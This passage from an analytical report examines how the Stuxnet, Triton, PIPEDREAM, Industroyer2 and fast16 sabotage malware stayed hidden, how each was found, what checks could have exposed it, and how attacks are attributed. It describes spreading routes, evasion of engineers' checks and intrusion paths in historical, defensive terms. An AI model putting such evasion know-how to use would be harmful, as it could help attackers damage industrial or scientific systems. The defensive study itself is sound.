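Stuxnet's timing would also have made it hard to learn from repairs. Version 0.5 attacked only after the cascades had run steadily for weeks, and the 2009 version left about 27 days between attacks. If engineers had changed a supplier, retrained a shift or restarted a cascade, the change would probably have seemed to work for several weeks. When the failures came back, they would have looked like a new problem, particularly since, according to Sanger, no two attacks were exactly alike.

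The plant's output was also misleading. Its production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while A26 was losing most of its cascades. Output was still far below the centrifuges' design capacity, but a manager who watched the monthly total would have seen a plant that was improving apart from a bad batch of machines.

### Tests that would have exposed it

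The most direct test for the 2009 version was to measure rotor speed with an instrument that had no connection to the control system. It would have shown the rotors speeding up by a third while the control system's reading stayed the same, a combination that no faulty part or careless operator produces.

But a spot check would almost certainly have missed the speed changes, which lasted 65 minutes in every 54 days. Someone taking one independent reading a day could expect to wait more than three years to catch an attack in progress. Otherwise, the instrument would have had to record continuously for at least a month, on a cascade that was under attack. Engineers were unlikely to make such a recording unless they already suspected the speed readings.

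Listening would have been an easier way to detect the speed changes. Langner points out that experienced staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. The people Iran reportedly posted in the plant could therefore have noticed the changes, but they would have needed to be there during the right hour and to know that the sound mattered.

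The control system also showed signs of tampering. The 2009 version stopped the normal control program for up to an hour at a time, which experienced engineers would eventually have noticed with the diagnostic tools in Siemens' software. Infected monitoring computers also requested data from the controllers every five seconds that no legitimate program used. Langner, whose laboratory saw this traffic in 2010, thinks anyone at Natanz who had analysed it thoroughly would have realised within hours that something was wrong. But he was already studying the malicious code, so his estimate is a better guide to how long the analysis would have taken than to how long Iran would have needed to think of doing it.

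Detecting version 0.5 would have required different checks. Langner thinks it probably altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, so a second display connected to the same sensors would have been wrong too. A separate gauge would have shown the pressure rising. Operators could also have compared the weight of uranium entering a cascade with the weight leaving it during the hours of an attack. This comparison was less informative over whole months because the plant was already sending tonnes of enriched uranium to its waste tanks for other reasons.

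A simpler experiment could have shown whether the parts or the controller was at fault, even if no one suspected malicious software. The engineers could have moved good centrifuges into an affected cascade and installed centrifuges from the failing batch in other cascades. Failures in the suspect batch would have pointed to the parts, and failures in the good centrifuges would have pointed to the controller. Because the failures came in bursts a month apart, the experiment would have taken several months. It would also have missed the cause if every cascade used for comparison had an infected controller.

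### How long the misdiagnosis lasted

The date of the first damage depends on how much of the breakage Stuxnet caused, which is still disputed. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". Analysis published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011) finds no effect in the production figures, which were about 65 per cent higher in the second half of 2010 than in 2009. Langner accepts that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause, because nobody has published how many controllers were infected. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the types of frequency converter that Stuxnet looked for, though the speeds in its code closely match the IR-1. If the sceptics are right, some of Iran's supposedly mistaken diagnoses were correct for some of the machines.

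Sanger's article dates the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges to the summer of 2010, after Stuxnet had become public. The inspectors' earlier date is safer, because they had recorded the disconnected cascades by February, and their later reports, as described by Albright and colleagues, contain no second loss of that size.

It is also unclear when Iran learned that malware had damaged its centrifuges. The discovery of the code in June 2010 did not immediately explain the failures. In late September, *The Stuxnet worm* (2010) still reported only speculation that the target was Natanz or the reactor at Bushehr. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team ran no tests of its own that year and followed his published findings instead. On 23 November the head of Iran's atomic agency said that Iranian vigilance had caught the virus before it did any harm, but he did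 not say when. A few days later Ahmadinejad acknowledged damage to a limited number of centrifuges, so Iran knew by then at the latest.

| If the damage began | Time until the code was found, June 2010 | Time until Ahmadinejad's admission, late November 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007, with version 0.5 in circulation | 2 years and 7 months | 3 years |
| During 2008, as Sanger's sources say | 1½ to 2½ years | 2 to 3 years |
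| June to August 2009, when fewer cascades were enriching | 10 to 12 months | 15 to 17 months |
| November 2009 to late January 2010, when A26 lost 11 cascades | 5 to 7 months | 10 to 12 months |

Iran therefore took between about five months and three years to recognise that somebody had deliberately damaged its centrifuges. Five months is probably too short, since it assumes that Iran understood the failures as soon as the Belarusian company had the code. The range is wide because nobody outside the operation knows whether version 0.5 broke anything, and because Iran has not said when its engineers first linked the failures to malicious software.

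## How hidden sabotage software is found

A foreign antivirus company found Stuxnet while helping an Iranian customer whose computers kept crashing. Iran's engineers had not found it by studying their broken centrifuges. This offers victims some hope, because it suggests that attackers' own mistakes usually help expose covert sabotage software. Triton, a program that attackers planted in a Saudi refinery in 2017, is a clearer example than Stuxnet. In both cases, though, somebody had seen an earlier malfunction and failed to find the cause, so the attackers' mistakes did not expose the software by themselves.

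### Why Stuxnet reached so many computers

Stuxnet 0.5, an early version, spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. It reached a new computer when somebody shared an infected project or carried one on a flash drive. It exploited no flaws in Windows, according to McDonald and colleagues, and its makers programmed it to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. A copy had been on a public scanning service since November 2007, but Symantec recognised it only about five years later, after clues in newer versions pointed to older ones. The company knows of further versions that nobody has recovered.

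The June 2009 version had more ways to spread. It could spread from a flash drive through Autorun, the Windows feature that runs a program when someone plugs in a drive, and across a local network through shared folders and a flaw in the printing system. In March 2010 the attackers replaced Autorun with a flaw in the way Windows displays shortcut icons. After that, viewing the contents of an infected flash drive was enough to infect a computer, even one with every available security update.

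By late September 2010, about 100,000 computers carried Stuxnet, some 60 per cent of them in Iran. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* traces about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The March 2010 version accounts for 69 per cent of the 12,000, though this figure is uncertain because Symantec recovered only a small share of the copies. The April version was almost identical but spread much less, so the March version may have spread further just because the attackers started it on a less protected computer.

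Spreading this widely may have been a deliberate risk. Symantec suggests that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere to reach control computers that had no internet connection, and that they had probably completed their initial attack by the time anyone found them. McDonald and colleagues infer from the later changes that version 0.5 had not fully achieved its aims. If so, the attackers gave up some secrecy for a better chance of reaching the centrifuges, a trade-off of the kind Maschmeyer describes.

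### The crashing computers

*The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011) is an interview with Sergey Ulasen, who had worked for the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda. A customer in Iran had reported computers that crashed and rebooted at random. Ulasen first suspected a badly configured copy of Windows or a clash between two programs, which was as reasonable as blaming bad parts at Natanz. He changed his mind when he learned that many other computers on the customer's network had the same fault, including some with a fresh installation of Windows. A fresh installation removes most accidental causes. Moving good centrifuges into a failing cascade would have been a similar test at Natanz.

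The find also took some luck. VirusBlokAda's partner in Iran was a security expert and a friend of Ulasen's, and he messaged Ulasen after failing to solve the problem alone and then through technical support. They worked on it by phone on a Saturday, while Ulasen was at a wedding. On the Monday they set up remote access to an infected computer and eventually found the malware. Ulasen said he wondered how things would have turned out without that personal connection.

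VirusBlokAda said it found Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, according to *Experts Warn of New Windows Shortcut Flaw* (Krebs, 2010). The samples used the shortcut flaw, so they must have come from the March or April 2010 version, whose first infections Symantec dates to 23 March and 26 April. That version had therefore been spreading for only 52 to 86 days, whereas the June 2009 version had circulated for almost a year without anyone recognising it. This fits the idea that wider spreading led to Stuxnet's discovery, although three versions are too few to prove it.

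The repeated crashes were probably a mistake. Version 0.5 was designed to crash each computer once, 20 days after installation, to force a restart, so a single crash would not have been evidence of a fault. But repeated crashes had no obvious use to the attackers, and Ulasen described them as the exception to the software's expert design.

### Five months to work out its purpose

VirusBlokAda tried to warn Microsoft and Realtek, the hardware company whose digital signature the malware carried, but got no proper response from either. Ulasen then published some details online, and Krebs reported them on 15 July. The table combines Krebs' report with timelines from Symantec and the control-systems specialist Langner.

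| Date in 2010 | What became known | Days since the find |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | VirusBlokAda finds the malware | 0 |
| 15 July | Krebs reports it, and a researcher sees that it looks for Siemens industrial software | 28 |
| 6 August | Symantec reports that it can insert and hide code on industrial controllers | 50 |
| 16 September | Langner names Iran's nuclear programme as the apparent target, especially the Bushehr reactor | 91 |
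| 26 September | Langner says the target could be Bushehr, Natanz or both | 101 |
| 13 November | Langner confirms Symantec's discovery that the code manipulates a large array of motor drives | 149 |
| 15 November | Langner publishes ways in which the code could destroy centrifuges | 151 |

For the first few weeks, nobody outside the operation publicly recognised Stuxnet as sabotage. Frank Boldewin, the researcher who noticed that it searched for Siemens software, told Krebs that it "looks like this malware was made for espionage". His reading was sensible, since the program searched for industrial systems, and it shows why finding the code does not by itself count as detection.

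Most of the delay probably came from a shortage of the right experts. VirusBlokAda was a small company that could not afford a thorough analysis, and Ulasen admits that its inexperience with such cases slowed the work. Langner, who knew industrial controllers well, obtained a copy on 26 August and publicly linked the software to Iran's nuclear programme three weeks later. By then he could also draw on Symantec's work. Even so, in November he still thought that one section of the code might be aimed at a steam turbine at Bushehr. McDonald and colleagues later used version 0.5 to show that code for the same type of controller closed valves at Natanz.

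Press reports sometimes claimed more than the evidence showed. On 19 November 2010, Physics Today's *Worm disabled Iran’s nuclear centrifuges via their frequency controllers* reported that Symantec had shown how Stuxnet made the centrifuges useless, although how many it broke is still disputed.

Iran did not help the investigators publicly. Ulasen got no official response, and his Iranian friend asked to remain anonymous. On 22 August, Symantec saw that new infections in Iran had stopped appearing in its records of traffic to the attackers' servers, probably because Iran had blocked the connections. This suggests that somebody there was taking the malware seriously about two months after it was found, but Iran could have blocked the connections without knowing that the malware breaks centrifuges.

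### Triton's two shutdowns

A refinery's safety controllers stop the process when they detect dangerous conditions. The Triton malware attacked Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers at the Petro Rabigh refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. According to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, Triton's makers designed it to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. An explosion or toxic gas leak could then have looked like an industrial accident.

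The attackers entered the company's network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022). Around 29 May they used stolen administrator credentials to reach a workstation connected to the safety controllers. Some controllers accepted new code only after somebody turned a physical key to "program", but staff had left the keys on others in that position. The attackers put an early version of Triton on one of these, and within minutes the safety system shut the refinery down, as Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* recounts.

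That first shutdown was on 2 June. E&E News, an American energy news outlet, reports that Schneider specialists tested the equipment on site and took the controller to their laboratory, where they found nothing very unusual. They concluded that a mechanical fault had caused the shutdown, and the refinery restarted after a week. The attackers kept their access for the next two months and tested their programs several more times.

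The second shutdown came on 4 August, 63 days after the first, when six controllers tripped. Control-room engineers again saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. The refinery stayed down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue. This time the engineers looked beyond the controllers and noticed unusual traffic from the office network to the plant's workstations, which should have been isolated from that network. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5 per cent of the company, and the team found the Triton files.

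Even then, the sabotage could easily have gone unrecognized. CyberScoop reported that Schneider's technicians at first mistook the code for ordinary plant software. The refinery's systems also contained other malware, and for a while nobody could rule out a malicious employee. Aramco's investigators could not remove the intruders, so the refinery hired the American security company FireEye.

A safeguard against ordinary faults caused the shutdown. The controllers have several processors that check one another's program code, and they shut the plant down if the check fails. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, FireEye's investigators found that a failed check had triggered the shutdown, and judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had stopped the refinery by accident while developing the ability to damage it. The Justice Department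 likewise alleges that deploying Triton caused a fault that led to both shutdowns. An attacker hoping to strike later, possibly in a crisis, would have gained little by prompting an investigation in August.

Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 signs that the attackers produced before the second shutdown, and considers 14 of them relatively easy to notice. It estimates that if refinery staff had followed these up, they could have understood the attack in less than ten days. Its analysts made this estimate in hindsight, when they already knew which signs mattered. The laboratory dates full understanding of the attack to November 2017, about 90 days after the second shutdown. FireEye published its first analysis on 14 December.

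The slow response also gave the attackers time to interfere with the investigation. In mid-August they realised that the refinery had found them, and they deleted Triton's files from its workstations. Weeks later, according to Dark Reading, one of them broke into a file server to look for records of how the refinery had responded to the shutdown.

### Two tools caught before they did damage

PIPEDREAM, an industrial toolkit that Dragos and the US government found in 2022 before anyone had used it, may be a counterexample. Four American agencies issued a joint advisory that April without explaining how the malware was found, as Schneier (2022) noted in *Industrial Control System Malware Discovered*. Dragos and Mandiant, another security company that analysed the toolkit, also declined to explain, according to README's *U.S. warns of Russian hacking threat as dangerous malware snaps into focus*.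 In *Pipedream*, Dragos attributes its part to "our normal business, independent research, and collaboration with various partners", which is too general to show how the toolkit was found.

Investigators may have kept quiet about how they found PIPEDREAM to protect a source, such as an informant or access to the attackers' own computers. But without an explanation, the case is not evidence that investigators can find such tools without a mistake by the attackers. The attackers could, for example, have left the toolkit on an exposed server long before using it. Dragos says it is rare to analyse such tools before attackers have deployed them.

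Defenders caught Industroyer2 later in the process, after its makers had configured it for a particular target. The program sends commands to electrical equipment. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the security company ESET announced the discovery in April 2022. *Industroyer2 and INCONTROLLER* (INCONTROLLER is another name for PIPEDREAM) reports that both tools were caught before they caused physical disruption, and links Industroyer2 to Sandworm.

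Stopping this attack before it caused a blackout is encouraging for defenders, because Ukraine failed to stop Sandworm's attacks on its grid in 2015 and 2016. But the lack of a blackout does not show whether the attackers made a mistake, since good network monitoring or a warning from an ally could also have exposed them in time. These attackers also needed to hide only until they struck, while attackers who wear machines down over years must stay hidden the whole time.

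### Does the rule hold?

| Case | What led to the find | Time hidden | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, versions of 2009 and 2010 | Computers that kept crashing | Almost a year after the June 2009 release | Foreign antivirus company, at an Iranian partner's request |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | Clues in later versions | About 5 years after the 2007 upload | Foreign antivirus company |
| Triton | A second unexplained shutdown | More than 2 months after the first shutdown | Victim, with investigators from its part-owner |
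| PIPEDREAM | Undisclosed | Unknown | Security companies and US agencies |
| Industroyer2 | Unclear | Unclear | Ukraine's emergency team and a foreign security company |

Two fairly good cases suggest that mistakes sometimes expose sabotage software, but they don't show that this usually happens. Triton clearly fits, and the later versions of Stuxnet probably do if the crashes were unintended. Stuxnet 0.5 fits only indirectly, since researchers recognised it with the help of its more conspicuous successors. The role of mistakes in exposing PIPEDREAM and Industroyer2 is unknown. fast16, the most recent discovery, became public in 2026, long after this could have helped anyone using its results.

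The record contains only discovered operations, so it probably overstates the role of mistakes. Even if every known case had involved a mistake, attackers who make mistakes might still usually escape detection. Judging how safe a victim is would require knowing what share of mistakes lead to discovery. Nobody can calculate that share, because a malfunction that everyone blames on bad luck is never recorded as a case.

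The limited evidence suggests that victims can miss early chances to find sabotage malware. Neda's engineer suspected a flash-drive virus almost eleven months before VirusBlokAda found the malware. At Petro Rabigh, specialists had the affected controller in their laboratory in June 2017 but concluded that it had a mechanical fault. These were competent people who checked for the most likely causes, so other victims should plan to investigate again if their first look finds nothing.

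The cases suggest that a repeated fault is a good reason to bring in someone who will look for an intruder as well as a broken part, even though it doesn't prove sabotage. Ulasen became suspicious when the crashes persisted on fresh installations, and Petro Rabigh's engineers widened their search after a second unexplained shutdown.

### Why an isolated site may miss these finds

Outsiders took part in every case in the table. Petro Rabigh came closest to finding the malware on its own. Its engineers spotted the suspicious traffic, but it needed Aramco's investigators to locate Triton and FireEye to deal with the intruders. Foreign companies found Stuxnet and published nearly all the analysis of it. Five cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and public cases overrepresent discoveries by outsiders, because security companies gain customers by publishing their work, while a secret site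 that solves its own problem has good reason not to disclose it.

Still, although isolation makes a site harder to break into, it may also leave fewer people able to find malware that does get in. VirusBlokAda examined an infected computer by remote access, which would have been impossible with the disconnected control computers at Natanz. Langner downloaded his copy of Stuxnet from the internet, where it was available only because the malware had spread well beyond its target. If the attackers had kept a single copy inside the plant, neither would have had anything to examine.

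Secrecy can also delay the analysis, because an organisation may employ the specialists it needs but keep them from working together. Outside researchers inferred Stuxnet's target from its code and from public information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iranian engineers could have compared the code with the plant's wiring and failure records, and might have answered in days some questions that took outsiders months. To do this in private, a malware specialist, a controller specialist and someone who knew the centrifuges would have had to work together and be allowed to see one another's information.

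An isolated site can still use what others learn about attackers. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that FireEye had uncovered an intrusion by Triton's operators at a second facility, and gave details of their tools and methods. A secret site could search its own systems for the same traces without telling anyone. This helps against an attacker who reuses tools or habits, but much less against software written for that one site, since no other victim will have found it first. To find such software, the site would need its own investigators, independent enough to keep searching after the equipment specialists have declared the fault solved.

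## Sabotage of calculations that stayed hidden for two decades

Stuxnet broke machines, and Iran's engineers could count the broken ones. The malware fast16 changed the results of engineering simulations while the simulation software kept running, so any victims had no physical damage to examine. SentinelLABS described fast16 in April 2026, more than twenty years after it was built, and no victim has been confirmed. It is the closest known precedent for sabotaging a computation instead of a machine.

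### What fast16 did to a simulation

Engineers use simulation software to calculate how a structure or material will behave, for example in a car crash, without a physical test. fast16 had two main parts. The first copied itself between Windows computers on the same network and installed the second, a driver, which is software that runs deep inside the operating system. The driver waited for certain simulation programs and altered some of their instructions in memory as the computer loaded them, so reinstalling the programs would not have helped.

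Before anyone had confirmed which calculations fast16 targeted, SentinelLABS described the result as small but systematic errors. Symantec, in its own analysis published in May, found that the tampering was sometimes large. It happened only in full-scale simulations of exploding charges, and only once the simulated material reached a density that uranium reaches only inside an imploding nuclear device. A car-crash simulation on the same computer would have given correct results.

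Symantec found three methods of tampering. One immediately cut certain outputs to a tenth of their correct value. The other two reduced them gradually as the simulated compression increased, in the most extreme case to about a hundredth. Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5 per cent unusual. The gradual methods would have stayed within that range only at first. Symantec says an expert might have noticed something wrong even if the graphs looked reasonable, because the altered outputs would no longer have agreed with other values that depended on them.

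### How researchers identified the software

The driver contains 101 rules for recognising and changing particular sequences of instructions. SentinelLABS turned these into search patterns and ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and the strongest matches came from the software products LS-DYNA 970, PKPM and MOHID.

A match shows that a program contains similar instructions, but does not prove that the attackers meant to target it. Every PKPM file with a known date is newer than the driver, so the attackers cannot have based their rules on those files, though they could have used an older version.

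| Program | Main use | Date of the matching files | Symantec's finding in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA 970 | Crashes, impacts and explosions | October 2003 | Confirmed as a target |
| PKPM | Designing buildings, mainly in China | December 2005 to December 2014, one undated | Not mentioned |
| MOHID | Modelling coasts and other waters | October 2002 | Not mentioned |
| AUTODYN | Impacts and explosions | Not among SentinelLABS's candidates | Confirmed as a target |

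Published between the two reports, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* examined the code that altered the numbers. It concluded that the attackers had tailored this code to one physical process, though it could not identify which one. It described LS-DYNA as a likely target, but without solid evidence. Its best guess was that fast16 made engineers think a material was stronger than it was.

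SentinelLABS updated its report on 7 May with more precise search rules, but kept the same three candidates. Symantec then confirmed one of them, LS-DYNA, and added AUTODYN. It found that the driver's rules fell into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of one of these two programs. Symantec did not mention the other two candidates, PKPM and MOHID, but they are not quite ruled out, because Zero Day reports that there may be another target program that Symantec could not identify.

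### Why having the file was not enough

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 June 2005 | fast16's makers compile a small component that reports network connections |
| 19 July 2005 | They compile the driver that alters calculations |
| 30 August 2005 | They compile the part that spreads and installs the driver |
| 2016 or October 2017 | Somebody uploads a sample to VirusTotal |
| April 2017 | A leak of stolen American hacking tools reveals the name "fast16" |
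| 2019 | Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, the company behind SentinelLABS, finds the sample |
| April 2026 | SentinelLABS publishes its analysis |
| May 2026 | SentinelLABS updates its report, and Symantec identifies the kind of simulation affected |

The sources disagree about when the upload happened. SentinelLABS says "nearly a decade ago", the Chinese security company Antiy says 2016, and Zero Day says October 2017. The later date would shorten the time between upload and analysis from about ten years to eight and a half. It would also put the upload after the leak, and Zero Day suggests that one of the leakers may have been responsible for it. If so, the upload is not evidence that a victim had become suspicious.

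Even in April 2026, only one of VirusTotal's many antivirus programs flagged the sample, and with limited confidence. The file looked like an ordinary Windows service, and its makers had encrypted much of its content. Running it would probably not have revealed its purpose either. The driver does not work on Windows 7 or later, and on an older computer an analyst would have seen tampering only if they also ran the right kind of simulation.

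The leak included the name "fast16" but no code, and the sample on VirusTotal was named svcmgmt.exe. SentinelLABS found the sample while looking for early malware that used the Lua scripting language, and connected it with the leak through a leftover file path that contained "fast16". Zero Day reports that Guerrero-Saade and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, then spent years trying to decipher the code before they succeeded with the help of AI.

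A capable researcher therefore had the code for about seven years before anyone publicly recognised it as sabotage. With Stuxnet, that took less than two months. Attention probably explains much of the difference. Stuxnet was spreading when researchers found it, and several companies were studying it at once, while fast16 was an old file that seemed to be harming nobody. SentinelLABS warns that other important tools may remain unrecognised in collections of old samples.

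### What happened to the victims

According to Zero Day, it is unclear whether the victims ever found fast16 on their computers. They may have found it within months and kept quiet, or learned of it from the news in 2026. Fast16 stayed out of public view for twenty years, but the victims may have detected it sooner.

The date of the attack is also unknown and may be earlier than the 2005 build. Symantec thinks the attackers added support for different versions of the simulation software over several years, as their targets changed versions. The driver compiled in July 2005 already contains all the groups of rules, so if Symantec is right, the operation was probably under way before then, using earlier copies of fast16 that nobody has found. Alternatively, the attackers could have learned in advance which versions their targets owned and prepared for all of them.

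One hint that the engineers noticed a problem is that the attackers seem to have added rules for an older version of the software after rules for a newer one. Symantec, which calls this evidence anecdotal, suggests that the users went back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. The older version would have given correct results until then, so the engineers could reasonably have blamed a bug in the newer one. If Symantec is right, the victims noticed the damage but didn't recognise it as deliberate, much like Iran's engineers at Natanz.

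It is less clear what the false results led them to believe. Zero Day says that fast16 made successful simulated detonations look like failures, so that engineers would waste time fixing a sound design. Symantec's own report leaves open whether the results showed false failures, false successes or just anomalies. In Symantec's test, the tampered simulation showed more compression than it should have. Albright expects the main effects were delay, wasted resources and low morale, and doubts that the wrong numbers ever reached a real device.

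### The case for an American operation against Iran

The most direct evidence about fast16's makers comes from the 2017 leak, in which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool included a list of drivers that NSA hackers might find on a target's computer. The list marked some drivers as friendly and others as reasons to pull back, which helped the hackers avoid interfering with other countries' operations. Its entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

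The NSA evidently knew about fast16 and did not want its hackers to worry about it, which would make sense if the United States or an ally had built it. But the entry does not identify the builder, and the NSA could have written something similar about a tool it considered inactive. SentinelLABS also found version-control markings common on older Unix systems, which suggest experienced engineers from a government or military background but not a particular country.

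SentinelLABS does not attribute fast16 to a particular state. Paganini wrote that the United States "may have" developed it, and Zero Day wrote that the maker was probably the United States, Israel or another ally. Zero Day's wording seems the most accurate, since the leaked entry would fit any of these countries about equally well.

The case that Iran was the target is also circumstantial. SentinelLABS points to public reports that Iran used LS-DYNA in research relevant to nuclear weapons. One of these, from the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), concerns "recent" Iranian studies, so it is weak evidence of what Iran was using in 2005. Albright's evidence is better. He told Zero Day that academic publications show Iran was using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time. He considers Iran the likely target because of the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers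 needed, but he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria.

American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, but Albright believes that the work continued on a smaller scale, mostly as computer simulation. That would have made the simulations a more attractive target, though his view is disputed. In May 2026 a discussion on the podcast Security Conversations, which included Guerrero-Saade, still described the nuclear target as "speculation" and raised the question of who was qualified to confirm it.

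### Antiy's reading

Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* treats fast16 as an American military operation and criticises SentinelLABS for not saying so outright. Antiy published it on 25 April 2026, within days of the SentinelLABS report. The response praises the report's technical work highly but argues that SentinelOne timed the report to intimidate Iran, when negotiations were close to collapse and another war seemed possible. It also points to the company's American government contracts.

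Antiy adds little evidence of its own about who built fast16 and relies mainly on the SentinelLABS findings. It also treats all three candidate programs as confirmed targets and concludes that the attackers wanted to undermine nuclear engineering, buildings and water management. Symantec's later analysis supports only the conclusion about nuclear engineering. Symantec's findings also do not fit Antiy's statement that the errors were often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit.

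The accusation about timing is hard to test. SentinelOne presented its work at an industry conference after years of research, which is an ordinary reason to publish in April, and Antiy gives no evidence of coordination with the US government. Publication could still have intimidated Iran without anyone intending it. Zero Day calls the revelations a reminder to Iranian officials that nothing in their nuclear programme is safe from digital sabotage.

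Antiy has a stronger case when it disputes the claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet. That figure counts back from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010, but Stuxnet's makers were already preparing it in 2005. Zero Day makes the same objection and describes the two programs as contemporaries. Antiy also says that Iran's investigators missed fast16 when they searched their systems after Stuxnet. This would be an important failure of detection, but Antiy gives no evidence that fast16 was on those systems.

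### Checking the answer on another computer

According to SentinelLABS, repeating the calculation on a separate system would have defeated fast16. This is much faster than counting broken machines. The hypothetical plant described earlier needed nearly six months to notice a 10 per cent rise in failures, because failures vary by chance. Two runs of the same simulation should agree closely, so a single comparison can reveal a 10 per cent error. Different computers may round numbers differently, which could hide a very small change, but most of the reductions Symantec found were much larger.

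But the second computer has to be truly separate. fast16 spread through the local network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation at the next desk would probably have got the same wrong answer. Another simulation program might not have helped either, since fast16 could alter both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. A safer check would have used a computer that had never been on the network and a separately obtained copy of the software.

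The engineers would also have to repeat the right kind of calculation. Because fast16 altered only full-scale detonation runs, a quick test problem would have given the right answer even on an infected computer. If one in twenty of a site's simulations were of the targeted kind and the engineers repeated some at random, 20 checks would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one altered run, and it would take 59 checks to reach 95 per cent. Repeating the most important simulations first would be quicker, since a saboteur is likely to target those. Each check requires only one more simulation, whereas repeating an AI training run could take months.

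Even a clear mismatch does not show which answer is wrong, or why. Engineers might suspect a software bug or a mistake in the inputs, especially in 2005. Symantec's Vikram Thakur told Zero Day that people still mostly trusted computers then. A physical experiment could have shown which answer was right, but if Albright is correct, Iran was relying on simulations because it had stopped doing such tests. The engineers could also have rerun an old simulation and compared the result with their records. This would have worked only with records from before the infection, and nobody knows when the infection began.

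## Working out who did it

Once investigators have the malicious code, they still need to find out who used it and which government, if any, ordered the attack. Lin shows how much these answers can differ with a hypothetical attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a Chinese citizen is controlling from Greece. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose boss recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence. The friend complained about the San Francisco site but never mentioned hacking. Technical work could trace the attack to Greece but could not settle whether Russia was responsible.

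### From code to operator to government

Investigators usually start by comparing the code with known malware. A match means little if the tool is widely available, but some matches are hard to fake. For example, Symantec found that the makers of Duqu, a spying program, had used Stuxnet's source code, the text that programmers write. Outsiders had only the compiled program, so Duqu and Stuxnet probably had the same makers.

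Attackers often reuse servers to save money and effort, which gives investigators another link. Rented servers also leave registration records, but these clues can expire. Lin notes that an internet provider may only briefly keep its record of which customer had which address. A victim that takes two years to recognise sabotage may find that this record no longer exists.

The hours attackers keep can suggest where they are. The 2014 American indictment of Chinese military hackers described control servers that went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. But in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2015) say that such patterns are easy to fake and that language clues are relatively easy to fake.

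Investigators often need to identify one person before they can connect an operator to a government. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike investigated a hacker who used the name "cpyy". Registration data connected the name to a real person, whose online photo album included pictures from an office. The researcher traced details in the pictures to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese military unit. The researcher could do this with openly available information only because the hacker had been careless.

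| Evidence | How hard it is to forge | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours, time stamps, language | Easy | Anyone with the code or server records |
| Shared code | Easy to copy from public samples, hard if it requires the source code | Anyone with the code |
| Servers and domain names | Moderate, since the forger needs servers linked to somebody else | Security companies, police, internet providers |
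| An operator's online history | Hard, since a convincing false life takes years | Anyone, if the operator is careless |
| Choice of target and inside knowledge of it | Hard, since the forger has to attack something it doesn't want | Mainly the victim |
| Informants, intercepted messages, sensors in the attacker's networks | Hard, since the forger has to deceive people it doesn't know are listening | A few states |

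All the ratings except the first row's are rough judgements based on what a forger would have to do. The table leaves out motive because an attacker does not need to forge it. Several states may want the same target to fail, and any of them can let suspicion fall on the others.

The last row shows the main advantage governments have over companies. After spies broke into American military and research networks in the late 1990s, in a case known as Moonlight Maze, investigators added intercepted communications and human sources to the computer evidence. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan say these sources made it possible to attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Lin adds that a state can place sensors in a rival's networks before any attack, as the United States reportedly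 did before North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014. To do this, the state has to guess years ahead which rival will matter.

### Attribution as a matter of degree

Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a process with three levels, rather than a problem that investigators either solve or don't. Technical analysts work out how the attack happened, operational analysts combine those findings with other information to build competing explanations, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Certainty tends to fall from one level to the next, because code can show how an intruder got in but rarely why. The process can also run in the other direction, such as when an intelligence report prompts a search for malware that nobody had noticed.

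Rid and Buchanan argue that the quality of an attribution depends on the time and skill available and on how careful the attacker was. Political stakes matter too, since governments spend more on investigating attacks that do more damage. They also want senior officials to challenge their analysts, if necessary by having a second team repeat the work. In their hypothetical example, Saudi investigators who traced the Aramco attack to local Shia activists might too readily assume that Iran had directed them.

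Their claim that attackers "reliably make mistakes" is less convincing, because almost all their examples come from published company reports, and companies seldom publish reports on attackers they failed to identify.

### Three suspects and two clues

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, makes these degrees of confidence easier to check. Suppose that one of three states, A, B or C, has sabotaged a laboratory. Before examining the code, investigators put the odds at 5:3:2, which gives A a 50 per cent chance of being guilty.

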